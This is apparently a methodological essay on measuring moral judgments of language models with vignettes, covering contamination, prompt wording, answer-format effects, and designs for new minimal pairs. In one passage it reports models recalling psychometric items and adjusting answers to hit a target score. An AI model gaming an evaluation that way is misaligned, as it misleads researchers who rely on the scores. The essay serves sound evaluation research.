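# Contamination, prompt sensitivity and answer-format artifacts in moral vignette evaluations of language models

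## What a moral vignette test measures and what can distort it

A moral vignette is a short story describing a moral situation, which a person or a model is asked to judge. Moral psychologists use vignettes as experiments. They write versions of a story that differ in some feature, then compare people's judgments of each version to measure how much that feature matters. Researchers now give the same kind of story to large language models, because people ask these models for moral advice and because the models increasingly act on their own. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of models. All but one collected verdicts, which are a model's answers about a case, such as "permissible" or "impermissible". Only 28 assessed whether those verdicts stayed consistent across similar scenarios or repeated queries.

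### A pair of trolley stories

The best-known moral vignettes concern a runaway trolley. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, presented three of them to 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website. In Switch, an empty boxcar is rolling toward five people, and a man can flip a switch that diverts it to a side track, where it will hit one person. In Loop, the side track curves back toward the five, so they survive only because hitting the one person stops the boxcar. Flipping the switch kills one person and saves five in both stories, but the death is a side effect of the rescue in Switch and the means of it in Loop.

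A factor is a feature that the researcher varies on purpose, like the causal role of the death here. Two versions of a vignette that differ in only one feature form a minimal pair. Switch and Loop come close to that. The more famous comparison, between Switch and Footbridge, changes two features at once. In Footbridge, the man pushes a large person off a bridge into the boxcar's path, so the death becomes a means and the man uses personal force on the victim. Averaged over countries, 81% of participants endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. A researcher who used Footbridge as the "means" story would report a gap of 30 percentage points, while the gap in the cleaner comparison, between Switch and Loop, is 9. Even Loop is not perfectly clean, because many people find it hard to decide whether the death there is intended or merely foreseen, as Awad and colleagues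 note.

### How a model's answers become a verdict

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how closely the picks follow the probabilities. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that the same prompt can therefore yield different text on different occasions. We learn rather little from a single answer to Loop, so the useful measure is the share of calls on which the model answers "permissible".

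Researchers can estimate this rate by asking many times. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) put each scenario to each of 22 models 60 times, with ten repeats for every combination of three question forms and two option orders. Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse and read the probability of the first answer token directly. This method needs no repetition, but it captures the model before any written-out reasoning and works only where the provider exposes the probabilities, which ruled out Claude.

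Their prompt told the model to reply with only a number. This forced-choice format allows only a fixed set of answers, which makes them easy to count but excludes others the model might have given. When *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed option to two-option dilemmas, the pattern of choices changed substantially.

Nearly all the models in such tests have also gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with suitable responses. It teaches a model to answer a question where an untuned model might continue the text. Developers often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes the model toward responses that human raters prefer. These steps can change a model's moral verdicts, so a result about one model may not hold for its successor. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023)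 compared two versions of GPT-3.5, the later one trained with human feedback, and found that agreement with people on moral stories was 32% for the earlier version and 20% for the later.

### The factor effect and its average

Suppose a researcher gives a model the Switch and Loop stories 100 times each, and it answers "permissible" 78 times for Switch and 60 times for Loop. (All numbers in this worked example are invented.) The factor effect is how much the judgment changes when one factor changes and the rest of the story stays fixed. Here it is 0.60 − 0.78 = −0.18, so making the death a means lowers approval by 18 percentage points. With 100 calls per story, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. With 20 calls per story, the standard error would be about 14 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence of an effect.

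The 18 points might still be specific to this one pair. So the researcher also varies other features, such as the number of people saved and whether the man is a bystander or a railway employee, and runs the pair with every combination of them.

| Rest of the story | Side effect | Means | Factor effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five saved, bystander | 0.78 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| Five saved, employee | 0.84 | 0.72 | −0.12 |
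| Fifty saved, bystander | 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
| Fifty saved, employee | 0.92 | 0.88 | −0.04 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.76 | −0.10 |

The bottom right figure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the factor effect averaged over all the other features that vary in the design. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2013) proposed it in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* for conjoint experiments, surveys in which people choose between options, such as political candidates, that differ in many attributes at once.

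The AMCE depends on the mix of stories. It would have been −0.15 if the researcher had used only the stories with five people saved, and −0.05 with only the stories with fifty saved. Averaging can also create a pattern that is missing from the separate results. Wasson and colleagues found that pooling a model's choices over several sets of vignettes and both presentation orders could produce an orderly ranking of moral values that did not match the results from any single set. The separate results are therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

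For the estimate to hold, *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* also requires that attributes be assigned at random, so that nothing else varies systematically with the factor, and that the order of the options not affect the choice. The moral part of MoCa used 62 stories from four earlier papers and took the difference in average approval between the means stories and the side-effect stories. No model showed a clear preference for harm as a side effect, although people generally do. But the 62 stories were not built as a fully crossed set, so other differences between the two groups could mask or mimic a preference.

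### What gets into the answers besides the morals

The earliest thing that can distort a test is prior exposure, which happens in training. UAB Reporter (2026), reporting on a *Nature* paper by the philosopher Joshua May with Google DeepMind researchers and others, describes models as having essentially memorized the internet, including the published moral test questions and the commentary on them.

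Wording also affects the results. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the moral conflict the same while changing how the story was told. It found that surface noise had fairly little effect on four models' judgments, but changing the point of view had a large effect.

Answer format covers the order of the options, their labels and the kind of reply the question permits. The *Nature* paper cites a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed between multiple choice and a brief open reply. Even the answer to a plain yes-no question reflects several influences, which *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates into stance, position, word and verdict.

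The model may also answer in an adopted role. Nie and colleagues put a one-line description of a person, like "Jane Smith is a liberal activist", before each moral story. Agreement with human judgments differed by nearly 19 points between the best and the worst description.

### Three kinds of harm to a factor effect

Whether any of this matters for a factor effect depends on how it falls across the two versions of the story.

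Added noise affects both versions of a vignette at random. Ordinary sampling error is one example, and more calls to the model reduce it. But noise can also shrink the measured effect, and more calls don't correct that. Suppose the model ignores the story on 30% of calls and picks whichever option comes first, and the researcher has put each option first equally often. Those calls split evenly between the options regardless of the story. Only the other 70% respond to the factor being tested, so a true effect of −0.10 is measured as −0.07.

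Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, give the general rule for people. If respondents report the opposite of their real preference with probability τ, and these swaps are unrelated to the preference, then

measured AMCE = (1 − 2τ) × true AMCE.

Answering at random on 30% of occasions swaps 15% of answers, so τ = 0.15 and the factor 1 − 2τ is 0.7, as above. They estimate a similar τ for human respondents, who picked the same option only about 75% of the time when the identical question was repeated moments later. Dividing by 1 − 2τ undoes the shrinkage, but this correction needs care with a model because it assumes a fixed preference behind every answer. If the researcher has defined the verdict as a rate and a model answers "permissible" on 78% of calls, the other 22% are not errors.

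A constant shift moves both versions by the same amount. If the word "permissible" itself makes the model 5 points more likely to choose that answer in every story, Switch rises to 0.83, Loop rises to 0.65, and the difference is still −0.18. Such a shift cannot create a difference between two stories that the model treats alike, but it makes claims about the level unreliable, such as "this model approves of diverting the trolley". A large shift can also hide part of an effect by pushing a rate to its ceiling. With 30 points added, Switch stops at 1.00 while Loop reaches 0.90, which leaves a gap of only 10 points.

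Of these harms, only a shift tied to the factor can create a false factor effect. In the trolley texts, for example, the diverted boxcar does "not hit" the five in Switch, while Loop describes it as not "killing" them, a word that Switch never uses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model would approve of both actions at a rate of 0.70 if the wording matched, but that the word "killing" lowers approval of the Loop action by 10 percentage points. The researcher records 0.70 for Switch and 0.60 for Loop, a factor effect of −0.10. Those two figures can't distinguish the effect of the word from a real aversion to using a death as a means, and further calls only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Prior exposure could also create a false effect if the model has memorized a verdict for the more familiar story and none for the other.

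Clayton and colleagues found that people's reliability hardly varied with the content of the options in realistic surveys, but researchers cannot assume the same of models. In the choices that Wasson and colleagues collected, violations involving physical harm never ranked as the least wrong under the original order of presentation, but did in four of the rankings from the reversed order, so the format changed how much weight a particular value appeared to have.

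Human moral judgments also shift with the order of scenarios and the wording of the question. Whether these effects are larger in models remains unsettled.

### Changing too easily and not changing at all

A usable test has to detect whether a model wrongly changes its verdict when the morally relevant facts stay the same, and whether it wrongly keeps its verdict when those facts change.

Unwarranted change is the easier one to see. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reversed the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas, and a base model's verdict flipped in 14.3% of pairs. After training on moral arguments that the model itself scored, its verdict flipped in 6.6%. The training made the model less sensitive to option order but no more independent in its judgments. It accepted the user's framing of a situation more often than before (7.5% against 5.2%), and its tendency to side with the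 narrator from both perspectives on a conflict barely changed.

Unwarranted constancy is harder to detect because it looks like a good result. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model that gave the same generic reply to everything would score as perfectly invariant. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) applied nine classes of morally irrelevant rewording to a published insider-trading scenario, and three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, committed no violation in any of 27,000 trials. The models may have a robust disposition against insider trading, or they may have learned to recognize this scenario and refuse. More rewording of the same kind cannot distinguish these explanations. A version in which the information is already public might, because a model that still refused to trade would be responding to the story's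 surface features.

A test needs both edits that should change the verdict and edits that should not, and someone has to decide beforehand which are which. Some edits are easy to sort. In May's example, planning a surprise party usually makes it acceptable to lie to a spouse, while the day of the week makes no difference. Sauter and Schirmer made edits that are harder to sort. They spelled out the benefits of breaking a rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family, and nearly all 22 models moved toward breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points. Someone who thinks morality should be impartial may count the response to family as a fault.

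The trolley pair has the same difficulty. A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, would give Switch and Loop the same verdict. A factor effect of zero could therefore come from a model that applies this view or from one that ignores the story. Varying the number of people saved helps to distinguish the two. A model that weighs outcomes should approve more readily of sacrificing one person to save fifty than of sacrificing fifty to save one, while a model that ignores the story will give the same answer to both.

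## Testing whether the model already knows the dilemma

A researcher learns less from varying the number of people saved in a dilemma if the model was trained on text describing how people respond to that variation. Contamination is the presence of a test item, or of discussion of its answer, in a model's training data. Outside researchers can rarely search a commercial model's training data, so they look for signs of contamination in its answers.

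### What the model may have seen

The model may have seen the story's text, people's judgments of the story, or arguments about the right answer.

Seeing a vignette in training raises a model's agreement with people only if the popular answer appeared with it. But a model that recognizes a story may treat a changed version as the familiar one and answer both the same way, which reduces the measured effect of the change. Sauter and Schirmer avoided trolley and lifeboat problems because they expected models to have seen them in online discussions. They took their scenarios from MoralChoice, a set of newly invented dilemmas. That set dates from 2023, so newer models may have been trained on it too.

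Published judgments do more damage to a comparison with people, because a model can repeat them. Nie and colleagues released the MoCa stories on GitHub with people's answers, labels for the factors in each story and, where the original papers gave them, the average ratings. A model trained on those files could copy the human factor effect on these stories without giving the factor any weight in others. To prevent such copying, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies*, asked that a model's training data contain no results from the experiment it simulates, but conceded that this is hard to enforce. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) shows that this kind of contamination is a realistic worry. The 21 models it examined on four psychological questionnaires could recall the items, understood the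 scoring rules and could adjust their answers to reach a target score.

Arguments in the training data about a dilemma's right answer can shrink or enlarge the measured effect of a factor. A model that has absorbed one stock verdict for "the trolley problem" may give that verdict to every version, while a model that has absorbed the philosophers' standard contrast between Switch and Footbridge will reproduce the contrast. It is debatable whether the second case should count against the model. A student who learns in a seminar that it is worse to use a death as a means, and then applies this to cases the seminar never mentioned, has learned a principle. So the important question is whether the effect also appears in stories that nobody has discussed.

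A researcher who doesn't know what a model recalls about a test can't tell whether the measured effect is too large or too small. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model recalls something about half of the minimal pairs in a test. If it recalls the published human effect of −0.10, and its own effect on the other half is −0.02, the measured effect is −0.06, three times the model's own. If it recalls a single verdict for both versions of each pair, and its own effect on the other half is −0.10, the measured effect is −0.05, half the model's own.

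### Asking the model to continue or recognize the story

The simplest check is to give the model the beginning of a story and see whether it produces the published ending. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used this check for *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, which reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated .95 with average human ratings. The scenarios came from five published papers and ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. According to the online essay *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, the researchers had GPT complete the opening of a scenario and concluded that the data had not leaked because its ending differed from the real one.

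A mismatch with the published ending is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the dilemma. A sentence that begins with someone copying a classmate's work can end in many sensible ways, and a model that has read the published version may still choose another. A match would have been good evidence that the model had seen it, at least for a long and distinctive ending. The check also doesn't show whether the model knows the ratings.

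With access to token probabilities, a researcher can look for memory without requiring an exact continuation. *Centaur* (2024), the paper that introduced a model trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments, did this with a method called LogProber. The method adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the successive tokens of a text, and fits the running total with the curve

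f(x) = −A(1 − e^(−Bx)).

If a model has memorized a text, it can predict the rest with near certainty after the first few words. The later tokens then add almost nothing to the total, so the curve levels off early and B is large. The researchers treated log B ≥ 1 as a sign of possible contamination and found none in any of the experiments they had collected for training. But they checked only the text before the first human choice, so the check covers the wording of the experiments, not their results.

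Another approach is to offer several versions of a text and ask which one is the published original. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic bias, shows that this test can easily mislead. It gave models four versions of a description of a place, three of them altered, and asked which one appeared word for word in a public dataset. GPT-6 Luna chose the unaltered text for 47.2% of 200 published descriptions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, but it also did so for 47.2% of 200 descriptions that had never been published. The model may prefer unaltered text whether or not it has seen it before. Jev-1.14 chose the unaltered text for 38.5% of the published descriptions and 31.0% of the unpublished ones, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.16). A test that uses moral vignettes could easily include unpublished ones as the same kind of control.

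Researchers can also ask the model to identify a dilemma's source. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers argue and vote on the same page about who was in the wrong. GPT-4o-mini first rewrote each post as a neutral dilemma without the forum's language. The researchers then asked the same model three times whether each rewritten dilemma seemed to come from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never attributed to the forum.

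This filter is strict, but it can remove posts the model has never seen, because a model could recognize the forum's typical quarrels about weddings and roommates in a post written yesterday. A model may also have learned the verdict even if it fails to name the forum. The 7.2% of dilemmas that survive are probably unusual, so results on them may not hold for the rest. The test is more informative for famous cases, because a model that names the trolley problem has at least connected the story to its literature.

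Asking a model what people answered in the original study has a similar weakness. Models can estimate human ratings of new scenarios quite closely, as an experiment described below shows, so an accurate answer may be a good guess. Only incidental details, such as the exact decimals or the sample size, would point to memory.

### Comparing published stories with new ones

A researcher can avoid these questions about memory by comparing the model's answers to a published story and a new one. If the model agrees with people only on the published story, contamination is a likely cause. This inference requires the two stories to be equally difficult and to differ in nothing else that matters, conditions that most such comparisons don't meet.

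*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested for contamination in a benchmark of knowledge questions, which unlike most vignettes have correct answers. A web search flagged 66.7% of the philosophy questions and 22.2% of those on moral disputes as contaminated. When the researchers changed the surface form of the questions, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points in ethics but only 2.1 in history. They take the agreement between the two patterns as evidence of contamination. But the agreement is loose, since accuracy in law also fell by 19.8 points, while the search flagged only 12.7% of the questions in the professional category, which includes law. Questions in law and ethics may also depend more on exact wording, in which case rewording would make them harder even for a model that had never seen them.

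*Discerning What Matters* (2025) compared vignettes from the existing literature with 12 new ones drawn from an unpublished database. The new vignettes differed in more than novelty, because the researchers also removed morally loaded language from them and tested whether models would ask for clarification before judging. A model might therefore do worse on the new vignettes because it had not memorized answers to them, or because they lacked the loaded words that signal which judgment is expected. To isolate contamination, the researchers would have needed to treat the published vignettes the same way.

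A disguised version of a famous case comes closer to a matched pair. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) asked models whether they would divert the trolley, then gave them an equivalent decision about an airplane crash. GPT-4o mini chose to act in 89.6% of its responses to the trolley story and 100% of those to the airplane story. For the 35-billion-parameter Aya-23, the figures were 30.4% and 100%. Aya-23's lower rate on the trolley story could reflect a learned reluctance attached to the famous case, but it could equally reflect an unintended difference between the two stories. GPT-4o mini's similar rates don't show whether familiarity affected its answers either, since a model that recognized the trolley problem in the airplane story would also answer both alike.

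### Keeping the words and changing the meaning

Researchers can also test whether a model already knows a dilemma by keeping nearly all of its words but changing its meaning, so that an answer tied to the original becomes wrong. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, did this with 30 scenarios from the 2023 study. They first put the scenarios in one format, so that a line about seeing a man lash his pony became "Person X lashed his pony". Then they wrote a second version of each, sometimes by changing a single letter. Cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". Traps for stray cats became traps for rats, and a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted prisoners.

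The study recruited 400 people in the United States and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the originals or the edits on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70B and Centaur) rated both sets, ten times each, after seeing a few example scenarios with ratings. Centaur is Llama-3.1 70B further trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. The instructions warned both people and models that some behaviors might seem bizarre and that the surprising words "are not errors". The paper's tables shorten GPT-4o-mini to "GPT-4", which is a different model, so quotations from them need the full name.

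| Who rated | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, edits | Correlation between own ratings of originals and edits | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | .54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .97 | .46 | .89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | .99 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | .80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | .83 | 1.25 |

The nearly perfect agreement on the originals is less impressive than it looks because people rated every original as clearly good (2.4 or higher) or clearly bad (about −2 or lower). A respondent who answered only "good" or "bad" would correlate .99 with the human averages on these items. The same caution applies to any high correlation across a mixed set of good and bad deeds, because a model can achieve one and still get the factor effects entirely wrong.

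A model that ignored every edit and repeated the human averages for the original items would correlate .54 with people's ratings of the edited items (first row). GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini did no better than that, and Llama and Centaur did only slightly better. The edits moved the human average to the other side of neutral for 8 of the 30 items, but did not do so for any of GPT-4o-mini's ratings. When "shaming" the elder was changed to "shaving" him, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82.

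The evidence is weaker for Llama and Centaur. After Schröder and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, neither model's correlation between original and edited items differed significantly from the human correlation of .54. So they also predicted each edited rating from the original one. Separate regression lines for people and the model fitted better than a single shared line for Llama (p = .007) and Centaur (p = .003). Both models' ratings did change with the edits, but less than people's did and on different items.

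### Clearer edits and newer models

Three researchers from the 2023 study later defended its conclusion with new data. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) objected that many of the edited sentences made little sense. In one, Person X rescued "a tree from an injured kitten", and in another he closed an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito". If people are unsure what such a sentence describes, their average rating is a poor standard for judging a model.

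The researchers reworded 72 of the scenarios from 2023, keeping each one coherent but changing the help or harm caused, the vulnerability of the person affected, or the intention behind the act. A sample of 727 people, representative of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity, rated the morality of each scenario and how confusing it was. The models included a version of GPT-5 from August 2025. The paper reports correlations and the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the model's ratings and the human ones.

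| Model | Correlation, originals | Correlation, rewordings | Squared error, originals | Squared error, rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .89 | 1.56 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .97 | .94 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5 | .98 | .95 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Qwen-3-32B | .97 | .95 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Both studies tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so newer models cannot explain the difference. These two models' ratings correlated with people's at .46 and .53 on the edited items from 2025, and at .89 and .94 on the coherent rewordings. The prompts differed, since those printed in the 2026 paper contain no example ratings, but it would be surprising if that explained so large a gap.

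The correlations alone don't prove that the models noticed the changes. For that we would also need the correlation between people's ratings of the originals and of the rewordings, which the paper does not report. We can use the squared errors instead. If GPT-5 had given each rewording the same rating as its original, its squared error would have grown by roughly the average squared change in the human ratings, assuming those changes were unrelated to its earlier errors. The error grew by only 0.20, which would correspond to a typical human change of less than half a point. That is implausibly small for rewordings that alter harm and intention, so GPT-5 must have changed its ratings in response to many of them.

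If the model's errors on the two versions were unrelated, the change it assigned to a pair would typically differ from the human change by √(0.90 + 1.10), or about 1.4 points. These errors would largely cancel in an average over 72 pairs, but a single pair would be a poor basis for estimating a factor's effect.

The confusion ratings support part of the objection. People found the edited items from 2025 more confusing (2.70 on average) than their originals (1.45) or the new rewordings (1.58), and they disagreed more about how to judge them. Models' answers were also 1.08 points further from the human average on those edits than on their originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced this gap to 0.63 points, which was still statistically significant. Also adjusting for how much people disagreed reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer significant.

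I don't think that last figure shows that the gap is gone. With only 30 pairs, the 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, which includes the full original gap. Adjusting for disagreement may also remove too much, because people can disagree about a clear sentence when it describes a real moral conflict. Dillion and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the result doesn't rule out models doing worse on difficult items. The regression also pools four models, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 alone handled the edits.

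Several of the failures were on items that are easy to understand, such as campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners. People rated this −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini rated it 3.81, almost the same as for wrongfully convicted prisoners. The model also rated trapping rats as immoral, though people mildly approved of it, and rated paying off one's debts before buying food for one's children as moral. The 2025 study therefore shows that a model can agree almost perfectly with people on published items and still miss a plain change of meaning. Its broader claim, that models generalize by the similarity of words and not of meaning, does not fit the 2026 results.

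In the 2026 paper, GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find a scenario correlated .81 with their actual ratings, compared with .31 for GPT-3.5. Researchers could use a model to flag confusing edits before paying people to rate them.

Another test relies on dates. A 32-country survey of family values was published on August 22, 2025, after the training data of GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B ended. Across countries and questions, the models' predicted averages correlated .60 and .50, respectively, with the real ones. These correlations are much lower than those for the moral scenarios, but contamination may not be the reason, because predicting how 32 countries answer questions about family life is harder than telling kindness from cruelty. The publication date also rules out exposure only to the new results. The survey was the fifth in a series, so the models may have seen earlier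 answers to similar questions.

### Memory or shallow reading

A model that ignores an edit may have memorized the original, or it may have read the sentence shallowly. "Cut the beard off of a local elder" sounds like an assault, and a model that judges by such cues would overlook "shave" even in a newly written sentence. Dillion and colleagues (2023) explained their own result in a similar way, suggesting that moral judgments depend heavily on a few features, such as an intentional agent, damage and a vulnerable victim, which a model may find easy to detect. Shallow reading of this kind would produce high agreement on ordinary items even without contamination. Schröder and colleagues had also reformatted their originals, so the agreement on those did not depend on the model being shown the published sentence word for word.

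The two explanations make different predictions about new stories. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher writes new items matched to the published ones in style and severity, makes an equally small edit to each item in both sets, and finds that people's ratings move by 3 points in both. If the model's ratings move by 2.5 points on the new items and 0.5 on the published ones, memory of the published items is the likely cause. If they move by 0.5 on both, the model is reading shallowly. Neither study included this comparison, because both began with published scenarios, so we can't tell from their results how much of GPT-4o-mini's insensitivity came from contamination.

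It also helps to ask the model afterwards what happened in the story. If it answers that Person X shamed the elder, it has misread the edit or silently corrected it. If it describes a shave and still condemns the act, the error is in its judgment. Nie and colleagues did this on a small scale, asking four models to explain their answers to ten moral stories each on which they had disagreed with people. An older model, text-curie-001, misstated the facts in three of its ten stories, Claude-v1 in two, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in none. Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 all seemed to follow fixed principles and choose the same action whatever the circumstances. This is a third possible reason for finding no factor effect, besides memory and misreading.

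Edited items also become less useful over time. The 2025 paper prints all 60 sentences beside the average human ratings, so the training data of later models may include the edited sentences as well as the originals.

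## Writing vignettes the model has not seen

If a story is new to the model, a researcher doesn't have to work out how much of it the model has memorized. Researchers have four main ways to get new stories: they can disguise published items, collect real cases that date from after the model's training, have a machine fill in a template, or ask experts to write from unpublished material. Disguising an item takes little work and keeps the existing human judgments, but the model may still recognize the original. Recent cases often come with people's opinions attached, but two real cases hardly ever differ in only one feature. Templates produce minimal pairs by the hundred, but the prose is stiff and someone has to check it. Experts write good stories, but slowly. Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) wanted dilemmas that no model had trained on for *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language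 Models through Defining Issues Test*, so the four of them wrote one each.

Many collections mix these methods. For the MoralChoice set, described in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues wrote 100 ambiguous scenarios by hand, ten for each of ten rules such as "do not kill". They then used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write 2,000 more in the same manner, and kept 680 after removing duplicates and incoherent stories. They also used GPT-4 to write 1,142 scenarios with a clear answer, and kept 687 after their own review and a vote by three annotators.

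### Recognizing a forum and remembering a verdict

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* used recent posts and also disguised them. Its 22,451 Reddit posts appeared between July and December 2024, after the GPT models' training data ended. The rewriting and filtering described earlier left 1,618 dilemmas that GPT-4o-mini never attributed to the forum.

Using posts dated after a model's training ensures that it has not memorized how readers judged them, but it can still have learned how the forum's readers usually judge. Readers sided with the poster in 63% of the judgments collected, so a model that always answered "acceptable" would match most of them without having memorized any. The filter is meant to keep this general knowledge from helping the model.

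To separate memorized verdicts from knowledge of the genre, a researcher could collect posts from before and after the training cutoff and sort each group by whether the model identifies the forum. If the model agreed with readers more on older posts than on new ones whose forum it identified equally often, that would suggest it had memorized verdicts. If it agreed more on the new posts whose forum it identified than on the other new posts, that would suggest it was using knowledge of the genre, or that typical posts are easier to judge.

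The filter also relied on one model's ability to recognize the posts, although ten models took the test. Disguising the posts created another problem, because readers had judged first-person posts while the models judged third-person retellings. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, which took its dilemmas from the same forum, found that point of view matters a good deal. One retelling refers to a husband's "verbal abuse", which strongly suggests a verdict. Another recounts a quarrel between a cashier and the sister who supervises her, and the prompt then asks about "the main actor" without making clear which sister that is. Researchers should have new readers judge a sample of the rewritten stories before relying on the old judgments.

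### Filling a causal template

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, built minimal pairs from a causal diagram. Researchers can't produce such pairs on demand by disguising existing vignettes or collecting new posts.

Each vignette combines an action, a harm and a good outcome. In the means version, the action causes the harm, and the harm brings about the good outcome. In the side-effect version, the action causes the harm and the good outcome separately. The vignettes also vary in whether the harm would have happened anyway (evitability) and whether the character causes the harm or fails to prevent it.

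GPT-4 then filled the slots with a character, an opportunity to act, a good outcome, a harm, an outside cause that would produce the harm regardless, and a preventable cause that the character could stop. It confused means with side effects when asked for both in one reply, so the researchers requested them separately and supervised that stage. A second stage added the sentences for the other two switches, and the researchers combined the pieces. Each scenario has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, so 50 scenarios produced 400 items.

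In one vignette, an architect called Noor can renovate a park. The vignette describes residents losing a place they love "as a means to" better facilities. In the evitable version, residents keep the place if Noor declines. In the inevitable version, they lose it anyway because the city has mandated construction. In the omission version, a colleague plans the renovation and Noor does not prevent it.

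In the first human check, 80 participants rated the strength of the outcomes in ten scenarios on a seven-point scale. They rated the severe harms 1.42 points worse than the mild ones, as intended, with no credible difference between the means and side-effect versions. Another 100 people judged the mild versions and found the action less permissible when the harm was a means (by 0.09, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.16) and when it was avoidable (by 0.24). GPT-4 and Claude 2 showed the same two patterns. The human ratings were also slightly harsher on allowing harm than on causing it, the opposite of what Fränken and colleagues had expected.

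These effects are small, and Noor's story suggests why. The story uses the phrase "as a means to" for the residents' loss, but the loss is a side effect, because the renovation would have worked just as well if nobody had ever used the park. In Loop, by contrast, the five survive only because the boxcar hits someone. A model that reacted to the phrase would show a factor effect even if it didn't follow the causal structure.

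The omission version adds a second person, so it changes who performs the renovation as well as what Noor does. Fränken and colleagues list this among the possible reasons for the weak results. Evitability can also interfere with the means factor. If the harm is enough to produce the good and will happen anyway, the good will happen anyway too, so the action achieves nothing. When the harm is a side effect, the action would still achieve something. Comparing the means and side-effect versions when the harm is inevitable may therefore mean comparing a pointless act with a useful one.

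### Building and checking one new pair

A better pair would build the causal role into the events and use the same words in both versions. Here is an invented one, with the harm as a means:

> Ruta runs a rowing club whose members have stopped checking their boats for damage. At the club dinner she can read out the inspection log, which lists the faults in every boat and shows that Tomas overlooked several of them. This will embarrass Tomas, and his embarrassment, not the list of faults, will persuade the others to check their boats again. Ruta reads out the log.

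In the side-effect version, the fifth sentence becomes "What will persuade them is the list of faults, not his embarrassment." Both versions contain the same words, so the effect can't come from a loaded word in only one of them. The order of the two phrases still differs, so half of the prompts should reverse it while keeping the meaning, with "is not his embarrassment but the list of faults" in the side-effect version and "is not the list of faults but his embarrassment" in the other.

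The next step is to ask a separate group of people, who won't give moral judgments, about the facts of the story. Their answers should differ between the two versions on whether the others would start checking their boats if Tomas missed the dinner, but not on other questions, such as how bad the evening is for Tomas, how much safer the club becomes, how likely Ruta's plan is to work, and how confusing the story is.

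The members respond to someone's shame in the means version and to information in the side-effect version, so readers might condemn Ruta for manipulating the members rather than for using Tomas. The researcher can check this by asking readers whether she treats the members worse in the means version. If they say she does, the pair cannot isolate the means factor, and the researcher needs other stories in which the harm works differently.

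A nonsignificant difference on the matching questions doesn't show that the versions match, because a large mismatch can go undetected in a small sample. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% interval around the difference is about ±0.47 with 50 readers per version and about ±0.17 with 400. The researcher should decide beforehand how large a mismatch to tolerate and recruit enough readers to rule out anything larger.

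The model should answer the same factual questions, in separate calls, to rule out a misreading.

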